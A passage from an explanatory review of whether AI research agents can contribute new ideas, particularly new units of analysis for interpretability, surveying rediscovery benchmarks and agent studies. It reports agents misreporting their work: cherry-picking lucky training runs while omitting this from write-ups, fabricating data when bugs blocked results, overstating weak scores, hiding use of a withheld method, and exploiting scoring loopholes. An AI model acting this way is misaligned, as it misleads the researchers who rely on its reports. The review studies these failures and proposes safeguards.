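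Agents had still more freedom in the weak-to-strong project by Wen and colleagues. Their score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Anthropic reports that two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% over a combined 800 hours. The agents designed every experiment, so they clearly supplied methods, but people chose the problem and the score. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

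Whether a test like this could reveal a new unit in interpretability depends on what it scores. In the earlier example, two neurons represent three concepts. A benchmark might ask for a description of each neuron and score how well the description predicts that neuron's activation. For neuron 1, an agent could answer "add 1 if A is present, and subtract 0.5 for each of B and C". For neuron 2, it could answer "add 0.87 for B and subtract 0.87 for C". These descriptions predict every row of the earlier table and score 100%. An agent that discovered the three directions could not score higher, because the benchmark's designers had already decided that an explanation consists of one description per neuron.

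The same problem affects the artificial benchmark on which Claude improved sparse autoencoders, because its score compares a learned list of features with a known list. A weight component would add nothing to the score, however well it explained the network, because it is not a feature. Improvement on this benchmark therefore can't show whether agents could have proposed a different unit.

A benchmark could avoid this by scoring an outcome instead. For example, it could ask an agent to stop a language model from predicting words for emotions while leaving its other predictions unchanged. The score would still reflect a human decision about what interpretability is for, but the agent could choose its own unit, whether neurons, features, weight components or something nobody has named. A better unit might lead to a more precise edit. However, an agent might also succeed by retraining the model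 until the words disappeared, without explaining how the model had produced them. To find out whether a winning agent had used a new unit, researchers would have to examine its solution as well as its score.

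## Tests in which the agent must supply the idea

An agent can win an optimisation benchmark with a familiar method, and an agent that replicates a paper is given the paper's idea. Rediscovery tests measure an agent's conceptual input more directly. Researchers withhold the known solution to a problem and see whether an agent finds one as good. Several groups ran tests like this on AI research in 2026. They mostly withheld ways of training or improving models, so the results are only indirect evidence about units of analysis, but interpretability researchers could borrow the designs.

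### Removing the method from a published paper

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, took five papers that leading AI conferences had honored in 2025. From each paper's code they kept the data, the scoring program and the older methods it had tried to beat, and deleted the paper's own method. They confirmed that the method came close to the published scores when put back, and they searched the remaining files for hints. An agent then had up to 24 hours on a single GPU to devise its own method.

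An agent built on GPT-5 attempted each task three times. It beat the older methods in only one of the 15 runs, but in that run it also beat the method that Garikaparthi and colleagues had removed. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly erratic.

One success in 15 would be a bad record for running experiments. It might be good enough for supplying ideas, because a field can use a good idea many times after finding it once. If each run independently has a 1 in 15 chance of producing a good idea, the chance that 34 runs produce at least one is

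1 − (14/15)³⁴ ≈ 0.90

Someone still has to pick out the good run, and noisy scores can make this very hard. Ren (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, studied systems in which a model proposes changes to an agent's prompts or memories and keeps the changes that score higher. Some changes were helpful, but the scores were so noisy that selecting by score was no better than chance at telling helpful changes from harmful ones. A good unit of analysis would be even harder to pick out, because researchers have no agreed score for one.

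The task in the successful run was itself about explaining neural networks. It came from a paper on TIMING, a method that explains a network's prediction about a time series by giving each point a number for its importance. The scoring program graded these numbers, so the agent could succeed by calculating better ones but not by offering a different kind of explanation. Calculating better numbers falls at the fourth level on the scale of contributions above, adjusting a known kind of unit.

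The way Garikaparthi and colleagues chose their papers also limits what the test can show. They started with 1,387 candidates and removed surveys, theory and analysis, so they might have excluded a paper whose main contribution was a new way of describing networks.

### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI gave its agents far more computing power in a test called InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* The agents had to invent a technique for post-training, the stage of training that follows learning to predict text, and use it to beat a strong existing method. The withheld idea was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The two models tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet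 access.

The agents did not have to reinvent SDPO itself. Epoch AI compared their improvement with SDPO's:

share of gain = (agent's score − baseline) / (SDPO's score − baseline)

As a hypothetical example, if the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent that scored 53.5 would have achieved 35% of the gain.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% on a generous count, but its method slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the permitted parts of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even this result probably didn't come from a new idea, as Sol seems to have copied older methods it had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

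Both agents nevertheless reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and used the ones that happened to go well. Suppose a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of five runs will be about 1.2 points above the method's true score, and the best of twenty about 1.9. In the invented example, 1.2 points would look like 12% of SDPO's gain. The logs show that both agents knew they were exploiting lucky runs. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up did not mention its own.

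Researchers can deal with this by having the agent name its final method, then rerunning that method a preset number of times and averaging the scores. Exaggerated claims of novelty are harder to deal with. Both write-ups described in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye had to check everything themselves. If agents produced many such reports, checking would become the bottleneck, as in case C of the invented project.

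*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2 December 2026) reports results for 13 models, some newer than Sol and Fable 5, on 45 AI research tasks written by about 60 researchers. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing 29.7% of the gap between the starting score and the best possible score. Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. These figures can't be compared directly with Sol's 15% on InnovationEval, because the top of the scale in RSI Bench is a perfect score, such as 100% accuracy, which may be unattainable, while in InnovationEval it is a result that people had obtained. On tasks about pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

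### Whether the idea or the execution was missing

An agent can fail a rediscovery test because it never has the right idea or because it cannot make the idea work. Epoch AI's further runs help distinguish between these explanations.

While Epoch AI was finishing the study, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by adapting a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these agents matched the original result.

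The table shows how to read such a comparison when the same agent attempts a task with and without the idea.

| Without the idea | With the idea | What probably held the agent back |
|---|---|---|
| Falls short | Succeeds | Lack of the idea |
| Falls short | Falls short | Execution, and perhaps lack of the idea as well |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Neither |

Fable 5 belongs in the middle row. It would have fallen short in any case, so its failure without the paper is weak evidence that it lacks ideas and no evidence that it has good ones. Astra's high score suggests that knowing the idea helps, but Astra is also a newer model, so the two effects are hard to separate.

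Agents score highly on running and debugging experiments, but making a new training method work takes more than that. A first attempt often gives a bad result, and the researcher has to decide whether the problem is the idea or the settings. Fable 5.1 abandoned an idea that people had already shown to work.

A laboratory that relied entirely on agents like Fable 5 would get only part of the benefit of its staff's ideas, so it might speed up more by improving how the agents test ideas than by looking for more ideas.

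### Questions from unpublished papers

Rediscovery tests based on published papers go out of date quickly. SDPO was a fair test for Fable 5 but was already compromised for Fable 5.1. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using papers that were not yet public. In its method, called shadow evaluation, an agent receives the central question of one of these papers, and the paper's authors review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

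The tests used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. For the first, the agent had to design an alarm that goes off when a certain kind of model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The second paper was about personas, the stable patterns of behaviour that language models show. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, GPUs and full access to the web.

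The agents did all the engineering without help, apart from one fault in the scaffold that Kirgis et al. had to fix. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve. But Kirgis et al. rated both of the resulting papers as clear rejections, giving the persona paper 2 and the tabular paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

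Both sets of authors found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents dropped these hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The tabular agent ruled out six approaches in its first fourteen hours. With more than a hundred hours left, it began writing a paper arguing that no alarm of the required kind could exist.

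The AI reviewers that the agents consulted rejected draft after draft, often for the same reasons the human authors later did. Neither agent started again, and both added caveats instead. Kirgis and colleagues report that David Africa, who co-wrote the persona paper, saw the agent's ideas become duller and more limited each time it gave one up.

Conceptual input includes the standards researchers use to judge an explanation, and these agents were much worse at applying standards than at proposing hypotheses. They could easily discard a good unit of analysis as a result. For example, suppose an agent had thought of learned feature lists but tried them on a few thousand samples, instead of the billions that Bricken and colleagues used. It would probably have got a list of little use, and might have concluded that the idea was wrong.

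The persona question is the closer of the two to interpretability, but it supplied much of the idea. The authors asked whether personas could be "decomposed, measured, and controlled as positions in a structured 'trait space'", and they told the agent to intervene on the weights, not the activations. They had therefore chosen the unit before the agent began. To test whether an agent can supply the unit, they would have had to ask a vaguer question, such as how to predict and change a model's behaviour in situations nobody has tried.

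These results call for caution, partly because two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them to write up negative results. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is imminent. However, the AI reviewers, which had no rival paper of their own, raised many of the same objections. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, failed at the tabular task in much the same way, though it found real data to work with.

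Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 properly, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limit applied to Epoch AI's runs, Fable 5's result on InnovationEval understates what the underlying model can do.

### How often agents' work contains a new idea

Another test is to look for new ideas in the agents' best work. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had seven models attempt 36 optimisation tasks from *AutoLab* (2026) three times each, and kept each model's best solution to each task, for a total of 252. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted these solutions into eight categories based on the code changes and the agents' notes. People then reviewed every solution that Claude had labelled a novel approach, and kept the label only if the central idea clearly went beyond established approaches to the task.

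Three solutions kept the "novel" label after human review, while 111 combined several known techniques and 16 exploited a loophole in the scoring. The three novel solutions came from GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code and LongCat-2.0, none of which had the highest average score. People reviewed only the solutions Claude had labelled novel, so the count leaves out any new idea that Claude overlooked. It would also help to know how many of the human experts' reference solutions would pass the same review, since making a program faster in a few hours rarely takes a new idea.

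According to Li and colleagues, all three solutions used familiar components in ways that the standard approaches did not suggest, and none introduced a new technical building block. For example, LongCat-2.0 found that a small set of bits in a network's normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through, formed a chokepoint for the network. An interpretability researcher might be glad to report this finding, but it concerns known parts of the network and does not introduce a new kind of part.

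Agents had more freedom in *A Society of AI Scientists*, a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv. According to *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 936 agents run by 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing 936 studies, reviewing one another's work and talking in chat rooms. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most experiments trained or probed language models with at most 14 billion parameters.

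Two Gemini models then rated 202 of the studies alongside matched preprints by people, with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agents' studies scored about two points higher for rigour and 0.39 points lower for novelty. These ratings are weak evidence. In *A Society of AI Scientists* itself, all 21 set-ups of AI judges that read only the text failed a basic check involving scrambled words. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) had earlier found that language models' ratings of a research method's innovativeness did not match how well the method worked.

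Ahmad and colleagues made a clearer comparison by staying within one subject, continual learning, which is the problem of training a network on new tasks without it losing the old ones. They compared 125 studies by agents with 166 papers that human researchers had published at major conferences.

| | Agent studies | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
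| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

The conditions favoured the human papers, which conference reviewers had already selected for novelty. The agents' studies had passed no such filter, and the agents could earn as much credit for a negative result as for a positive one. A fairer comparison would use every paper people submitted, or only the agents' best work. But the filter can hardly explain the whole gap. Maier reports that where agents and people asked the same question, only people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

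The 20% still amounts to 25 studies that introduced something. That figure counts a new benchmark the same as a new phenomenon, so the researchers also sorted the papers by whether they introduced a new concept, renamed an existing one or did neither. The same sorting would suit interpretability. The archive of papers, code and chat logs is public, so researchers could go through the studies that probe language models and note which units each uses.

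The agents showed little sign of taking up one another's concepts, the last step on the scale of contributions. Citation chains among their studies were no deeper than expected by chance. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader, much as the undirected agents of Wen and colleagues converged on a few approaches.

### Designing a rediscovery test for a unit of analysis

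Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915 (The Free Press Journal, *It's Soon*, 2026).

A similar test for interpretability would use a model trained only on text that predates sparse feature lists. Researchers would give it neural networks and tools for experimenting on them, and ask it to explain how the networks work. They would then see whether it kept using neurons as the unit of explanation or proposed something better.

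The model's training text has to end before the idea first appeared. The work on sparse autoencoders described earlier dates from 2023, but a cutoff at the end of 2022 would be too late, because Zeyu Yun and colleagues had already used a closely related technique in 2021 to break down a transformer's activations into a learned list of factors. Text ending in 2020 would still cover sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field used in 1996 to learn a list of features for natural images. That seems fair, because the people who proposed sparse feature lists knew about sparse coding too. The model would have to supply the idea of explaining a network with such a list.

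Other dates would give other tests.

| Text ends in | Units the model could have read about | Human idea it might rediscover |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Neurons | Directions |
| 2020 | Neurons, directions and circuits | Learned lists of features |
| 2024 | All of these and learned lists | Weight components |

The last version would be the cheapest to run because some models released in 2025 have training data that ends in 2024. For the earlier dates, researchers would need to train a model from scratch.

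#### Keeping the answer out

It is hard to be sure that text comes from before a given date. Website owners edit old pages, and a collection of documents may give the wrong year for some of them. Later stages of training add another risk, because developers often teach a model to use tools with examples written by newer models, which may mention sparse features in passing. Researchers could search the training text for telltale terms and question the finished model about them. They should also read the model's logs, because GPT-6 Astra's search for "SDPO" in the code revealed that it knew the term.

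The tools can also reveal the answer. A toolkit with a ready-made function for learning sparse lists would almost reveal it outright, while one that displayed one neuron at a time would steer the agent towards neurons. A better toolkit would provide the raw weights and activations along with general mathematical software. The task needs equally careful wording, given how much the persona question disclosed.

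A model trained on old text might also fail because it is a poor researcher, since the text of 2020 contains no records of AI agents doing research for it to learn from. To check for this, the researchers could use the comparison from InnovationEval and run the same model again with a paragraph describing sparse feature lists. If the model succeeded only with the paragraph, it had lacked the idea. If it failed both times, the researchers would learn little about its ideas.

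#### Scoring the answer

The simplest way to score the test is to ask whether the agent came up with sparse feature lists. A better way is to measure how useful its explanation is, whatever unit it uses. A separate program could use the explanation to predict how the network responds to new inputs, and what happens when someone edits part of it. The score would then be

(agent's accuracy − accuracy with neurons) / (accuracy with feature lists − accuracy with neurons)

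Suppose explanations in terms of neurons predict the effect of 40% of edits, explanations in terms of feature lists predict 70%, and the agent's explanation predicts 61%. The agent improves on neurons by 21 points and feature lists improve on them by 30, so the agent scores 21/30, or 0.7. A score above 1 would mean the agent had found something better than the historical answer, at least for predicting the effects of edits.

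All the explanations would have to be equally short, because a complete copy of the network would predict its behaviour perfectly without explaining it. In the two-neuron layer described earlier, a list of activations for every combination of A, B and C would also predict everything. That list has only eight rows, but with thirty concepts it would have more than a billion. An explanation in terms of directions would need only thirty entries. The test should therefore include networks with many concepts, some of them present together, or the agent would have no reason to look beyond neurons.

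Each agent would need many runs, since good ideas may turn up in only a few. The researchers should then score every explanation again on new inputs and edits, so that an agent could not win through a lucky run.

#### Demanding the historical answer

A test in physics can reasonably demand the historical answer. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity accounts for the difference, and a rival theory would have to as well. Anyone could check the model's equations against this figure and against later observations, such as the bending of starlight by the Sun.

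No measurement singles out sparse feature lists in the same way, and Leask and colleagues were unsure whether a uniquely correct list exists. A test that required feature lists would fail an agent that stayed with neurons and explained the networks well, even though that agent might have reached the conclusion that some researchers returned to in 2026.

The comparison with history is also unfair because many people worked on the problem during the ten years between the paper by Szegedy and colleagues on directions and the first sparse autoencoder features for language models, while a single agent would have a week. A human control group would give a better idea of what to expect. Interpretability researchers could not take part, because they know the answer, but statisticians or physicists who had never read about the field could attempt the same task with the same tools. Neuroscientists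 would be less suitable, since many of them know sparse coding well and might try it first.

An agent might also do better than human researchers did and still fail the test. If a model trained on text up to 2020 skipped feature lists and split the weights into components, it would have reached an idea that people first published in 2025, but a test that accepted only feature lists would give it no credit.

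## What agents do in interpretability research today

Agents already explain neurons, features and circuits, and a few have redesigned the sparse autoencoder. The designs of these projects are detailed enough to show which units of analysis people gave the agent and what the agent added, though nobody set up the projects to test whether an agent could supply a unit.

### Describing functions and circuits

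*AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) describes some early interpretability agents from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each agent had to describe a function it could not see inside, such as an artificial neuron that responds to ground transport. An agent might test the words "tree", "happiness" and "car", find that "car" gave the highest output, and then test planes and boats. The researchers compared each agent's description with the true one. The agents failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately, probably because they tested too few inputs where a function behaved irregularly.

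Sarah Schwettmann, who co-led the work, hoped that such agents might discover new experimental techniques. They had little chance of discovering a new unit, because they saw only the inputs and outputs of one function and so had no parts to regroup.

By March 2026 agents were explaining the parts of whole circuits. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Tal Haklay and colleagues gave an agent six circuits that people had already found and explained, ranging from 8 attention heads in GPT-2 Small to 64 in LLaMA-7B. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, worked on one component at a time. In each round it read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses about the component's role, and chose its next experiments from four tools:

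- turn the activations at a middle layer into word predictions;
- replace a component's output with its output on a different prompt;
- show which words an attention head attends to;
- list the position of each word in a prompt.

It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then sorted the components into groups with similar roles.

One of the circuits identifies indirect objects. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary". To test whether a head in this circuit works only when the nouns refer to people, the agent wrote a prompt in which a company sends a proposal to a client. The agent's explanations often matched the published ones, but so did those of a simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one pass.

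Claude may also have memorised some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the indirect-object circuit without having it run any experiments, it listed the heads by number with the role of each. It had shown no sign of recognising the circuit while analysing it, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms. But in one case the simpler system called a head a "name mover", the human researchers' name for it.

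To measure how much Claude relied on memory, they mixed each experimental result with a shuffled copy of itself:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy fell sharply once α passed 0.7, so Claude was using the evidence. An agent that relied only on memory would have done equally well at every value of α. Below 0.7, accuracy hardly changed. Claude may have used memory to make up for the missing evidence, or it may still have been able to detect the pattern despite the noise.

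The published explanations also had faults. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, as attending to the previous word. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 more texts and found that the previous word received the most attention only 42% of the time. Agents can therefore help correct the labels people have given to units, even when the agents keep the same units.

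### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that does not depend on agreement with a published explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should hardly change the model's predictions.

An attention head has one set of weights that determines which words it reads from and another that determines what information it passes on. The researchers swapped each set separately between two heads and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed. They defined the distance between the heads as the average of the two changes.

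In a good grouping, each head is close to the others in its group and far from the rest. The silhouette score expresses this as

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a head's average distance to the others in its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6. A negative score means that the head would fit better in another group. The table gives the average scores for five of the circuits.

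| Circuit | Random groups | Human groups | Agent's groups, average | Agent's groups, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

On average, the agent's groups were worse than the human ones for every circuit. Its best groups beat the human ones for three of the five circuits, but picking the best of 15 attempts overstates how well the agent usually does.

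A grouping that no person has proposed can score well on this measure, but the units being grouped are always attention heads. If an agent proposed a component spread over several layers, like those Braun and colleagues looked for, the researchers could not score it because they would have no pair of heads to swap.

### Circuits with a known answer

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, dealt with recall by using unfamiliar circuits. Their benchmark is 84 small transformers that other researchers derived from short programs, so the program shows the correct role of each of the 163 components. One program computes what fraction of the letters so far are x. For the input x, a, x, one layer marks each x, producing 1, 0, 1, and an attention head averages the marks up to each point, producing 1, 1/2, 2/3.

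The agent HyVE observes a component, states a hypothesis in its own words and tests it by interfering with the component. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries another. HyVE sees the five roles that people defined for the benchmark (indicator, aggregator, router, mapper and combiner) only after it has finished with every component. It then has to choose one role for each.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, HyVE chose the correct role 79% of the time, compared with 44% for always answering "mapper", the most common role. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it correctly identified what the whole model was doing in 83% of cases. The stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations. They more often failed later, through incomplete test plans, faulty code or unresolved hypotheses. GPT-5.4, for example, planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. The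 agents of Kirgis and colleagues also began with reasonable hypotheses but tested them badly.

HyVE also did fairly well on a natural model, Llama-3-8B. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, it correctly explained 8 of the 10 components in a circuit that Llama uses to add three numbers.

Khan and colleagues withheld the five roles from HyVE until the end, which came close to the comparison proposed earlier, in which an agent works without a human concept. HyVE could describe roles without the list, though it had presumably read many similar descriptions in training. It could not reconsider what counted as a component, and if it had discovered a sixth kind of role, it would still have had to pick one of the five.

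### Searching lists of features

A researcher has to find the relevant features in a learned list before explaining them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Javier Ferrando, describes InterpAgent, which both finds and explains features.

When a user wants features related to Spanish, InterpAgent takes prompts in Spanish and other languages and records how strongly each feature responds to each prompt. It links prompts that produce similar responses and divides them into groups, then looks for features that respond much more strongly to one group than to the others. The search is broad, and a language model then keeps only 0.2% to 4% of the candidates.

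To explain a feature, InterpAgent writes 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 similar ones that should not. It scores the explanation on seven measures and revises it up to four times. A revision ranked above the original for 83% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini. These figures are weak evidence of improvement, because a random ranking of an original explanation and four revisions would put a revision first 80% of the time. Individual cases are more convincing. For example, the original explanation of one feature was about understanding technology and troubleshooting, but InterpAgent recognised in its revisions that the feature responded to informal French.

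Another feature had two quite different explanations that fitted about equally well, one about code and equations and the other about medical research. InterpAgent flagged it as polysemantic. The cat-and-car neuron gave people a reason to look for another kind of unit, but InterpAgent only reports the competing explanations. It can search neurons as well as features, but the user chooses which.

Tan and colleagues compared ten agents on the 20 concepts in SAEScientist-Bench, the feature-finding test described earlier. The best agent, built on Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for features chosen by experts. One part of this score measures how prominent the feature is in relevant texts:

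100 × 2rₑ / (r + rₑ)

Here r is the average position of the agent's feature when all features are ranked by activation, and rₑ is the same for the expert's feature. If the expert's feature comes 10th and the agent's comes 30th, the agent scores 50. If the positions are reversed, it scores 150. An agent can do better than the expert, but the highest average was only 75.

The agents were fairly good at designing comparisons to rule out misleading features, but they often misread the results. They also had trouble telling the format of a text from its subject. For a concept such as tax filing, an agent could easily confuse a feature that represents the layout of forms with one that represents tax.

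Better judgement would help with both problems, but it would not bring the agents closer to a new unit. If the model represented Portuguese with several features together, an agent that discovered this could not report it, because the benchmark accepts only one feature number.

### Open-ended questions

Researchers can also give an agent a much vaguer task. *You and Your Research Agent* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, used an agent called Scribe. In one early trial, staff gave Scribe a genomics model called Evo 2, a sparse autoencoder for it and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. Scribe found one that responds to the genome's ribosomal RNA regions. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported the same feature, and Goodfire does not discuss whether the model behind Scribe had been trained on their paper.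 Scribe decided which features were interesting, but it chose from features that people had already provided.

Goodfire found that its agents tended to be too optimistic. Some made up data when a bug kept them from getting real results. Others described an F1 score of 0.5 as a meaningful signal, or accepted a perfect score caused by an error in the code. Human verification became the main bottleneck, as it does in case C of the invented project.

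*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that generates hypotheses about many aspects of AI models. A person describes a topic and sets the objectives and success criteria. One agent writes hypotheses, drawing on a graph of 13,000 studies of how AI models work and a database of 43 million papers from 26 fields. Other agents test the hypotheses using a library of 32 existing methods, check the results and decide what to revise.

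In one of its case studies, Mechanist examined how language models deal with beliefs. A model may know that the 2026 World Cup final was in New Jersey and then read that James believes it was in Los Angeles. Mechanist distinguished three kinds of question:

1. Where was the final? (The model has not read about James.)
2. Where was the final? (The model has read about James.)
3. Where does James believe the final was?

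It ranked attention heads by their importance for the second and third kinds of question, then switched off the most important ones. In Pythia-1B, switching off one head reduced accuracy on the third kind from 0.86 to 0.34, and switching off a few others reduced accuracy on the second kind from 0.78 to 0.21. Wang and colleagues call these heads "belief heads".

The three kinds of question are a conceptual contribution, but they don't introduce a new unit. Wang and colleagues credit Mechanist with defining them, although earlier work had already shown that models confuse facts with other people's beliefs. "Belief head" is a new label for an old unit, the attention head, as "name mover" was. The library of methods may make new units less likely. A method for switching off attention heads can only produce findings about attention heads, so Mechanist might have to invent a method before it could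 test a hypothesis about a new kind of unit.

Wang and colleagues also report that Mechanist's hypotheses scored higher for novelty, impact and testability than those of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A high novelty score could reflect either a new unit or a new claim about an old one.

### Redesigning the sparse autoencoder

Agents have come closest to a new unit when working on the method that produces features. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, David Chanin describes leaving Claude Opus 4.6 to run overnight on *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the artificial benchmark mentioned earlier. In each round, Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an autoencoder for about 20 minutes and reported the results. Chanin occasionally edited the list of ideas. Five changes accounted for the improvement in the autoencoders.

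| Change to the autoencoder | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|
| Allow more active features early in training, then gradually fewer | An option in Chanin's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
| Partly separate the training of shorter lists from that of the longer lists containing them | An option in Chanin's code, with a hint from him |
| Correct the estimated feature strengths in a second step | A 2010 paper that Claude found |
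| Give more weight to inputs with large errors | A recent paper that Claude found |
| Sort the features by how often they activate | Chanin |

The second-step correction impressed Chanin most. An ordinary sparse autoencoder of this type estimates the strength of every feature and keeps only the strongest features. Claude's version then reconstructs the activations from those features, computes what is missing, adds 30% of the resulting correction to the strengths, and again keeps only the strongest features.

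The two-neuron layer shows why this can help. When A and B are both present, the readings along their directions are 0.5 each, but the correct strength is 1. A reconstruction from those readings accounts for half of the activations. The missing half gives readings of 0.25 along both A and B. The correction adds 30% of that, or 0.075, which raises each strength from 0.5 to 0.575. Repeating the correction would bring both strengths closer to 1.

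In this example the correction does not change the three directions, although in a real autoencoder training may change them too. The second step changes how the autoencoder calculates feature strengths, and the other four changes affect how it trains. All five changes keep the assumption that activations are sums of directions. Claude had no reason to question that assumption, because the benchmark's artificial data are built that way.

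The method was also less new than it seemed to Chanin. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that an ordinary sparse autoencoder has the form of a single step of the 2010 algorithm, so Claude had in effect added another step. A commenter on Chanin's post noted that interpretability researchers had tried related algorithms in 2024.

Bart Bussmann, one of the researchers who questioned whether canonical units exist, had given his own Claude agents the same task two weeks earlier. The agents found a different method and reached a higher F1 score, 0.989. For each active feature, their method estimates whether removing it would make the reconstruction worse, and drops the feature if it would not. This removes about a third of the active features, but the output is still a list of directions and strengths.

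On real language models, the second step seemed to stop working at the 30% setting, and at lower settings Chanin could not distinguish any benefit from noise. Testing one change properly can cost more than $1,000. He suspects that Claude partly tailored its design to the one artificial model it trained on.

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues at Sakana AI, 2026) gave agents a similar task on two real models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The researchers supplied the evaluation, the computing budget and a standard sparse autoencoder to start from. The goal was to reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active features, while preserving the model's behaviour and keeping the features in use.

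An agent built on Claude Opus 5 replaced an autoencoder's single-step encoder with one that uses two rounds of selection and four steps of refinement. The second round chooses features to account for what the first missed. The agent also changed how the autoencoder learned its directions. Reconstruction error fell by 29–54%, but training took about 40 times as long. Results also got worse on a test of the effects of altering particular features, so Lange and colleagues conclude that the better reconstruction does not establish better interpretability.

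Other studies give reasons for this caution. SynthSAEBench shows that an autoencoder that selects features one at a time can improve its reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between directions in superposition. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares such an autoencoder with a standard one on GPT-2 Small, with about 32 features active at once.

| | Standard (TopK) | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations explained | 89% | 98% |
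| Duplicated features | 27 | 517 |
| Consistency between training runs, first measure (MCC) | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Consistency between training runs, second measure (DCS) | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The second type reconstructs activations much better but has many more duplicated features. Across training runs with different random seeds, its features are more consistent by one measure and less consistent by the other. We therefore cannot treat better reconstruction as evidence of better features, and an agent that optimizes for it may even make them worse.

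### What the next level would require

The table places each system on the scale of contribution. Where an agent's work covers several levels, the table gives the highest.

| System | Units people supplied | What the agent contributed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT agents (Gordon) | A function or artificial neuron | Test inputs and a description | 3 |
| Circuit agent (Haklay and colleagues) | Heads and layers in a circuit | Roles and groups | 3 |
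| HyVE (Khan and colleagues) | Heads and layers in a circuit | Roles and tests | 3 |
| InterpAgent (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando) | Learned features or neurons | Relevant features and explanations | 3 |
| SAEScientist-Bench agents (Tan and colleagues) | A list of 131,072 features | Test texts and a choice of feature | 2 |
| Scribe (Goodfire) | A trained sparse autoencoder | Interesting features and their likely meaning | 3 |
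| Mechanist (Wang and colleagues) | Attention heads and other familiar parts | Questions, hypotheses and a label for certain heads | 3 |
| Agents of Chanin, Bussmann, and Lange and colleagues | Features from a learned list | New ways of calculating or learning the features | 4 |

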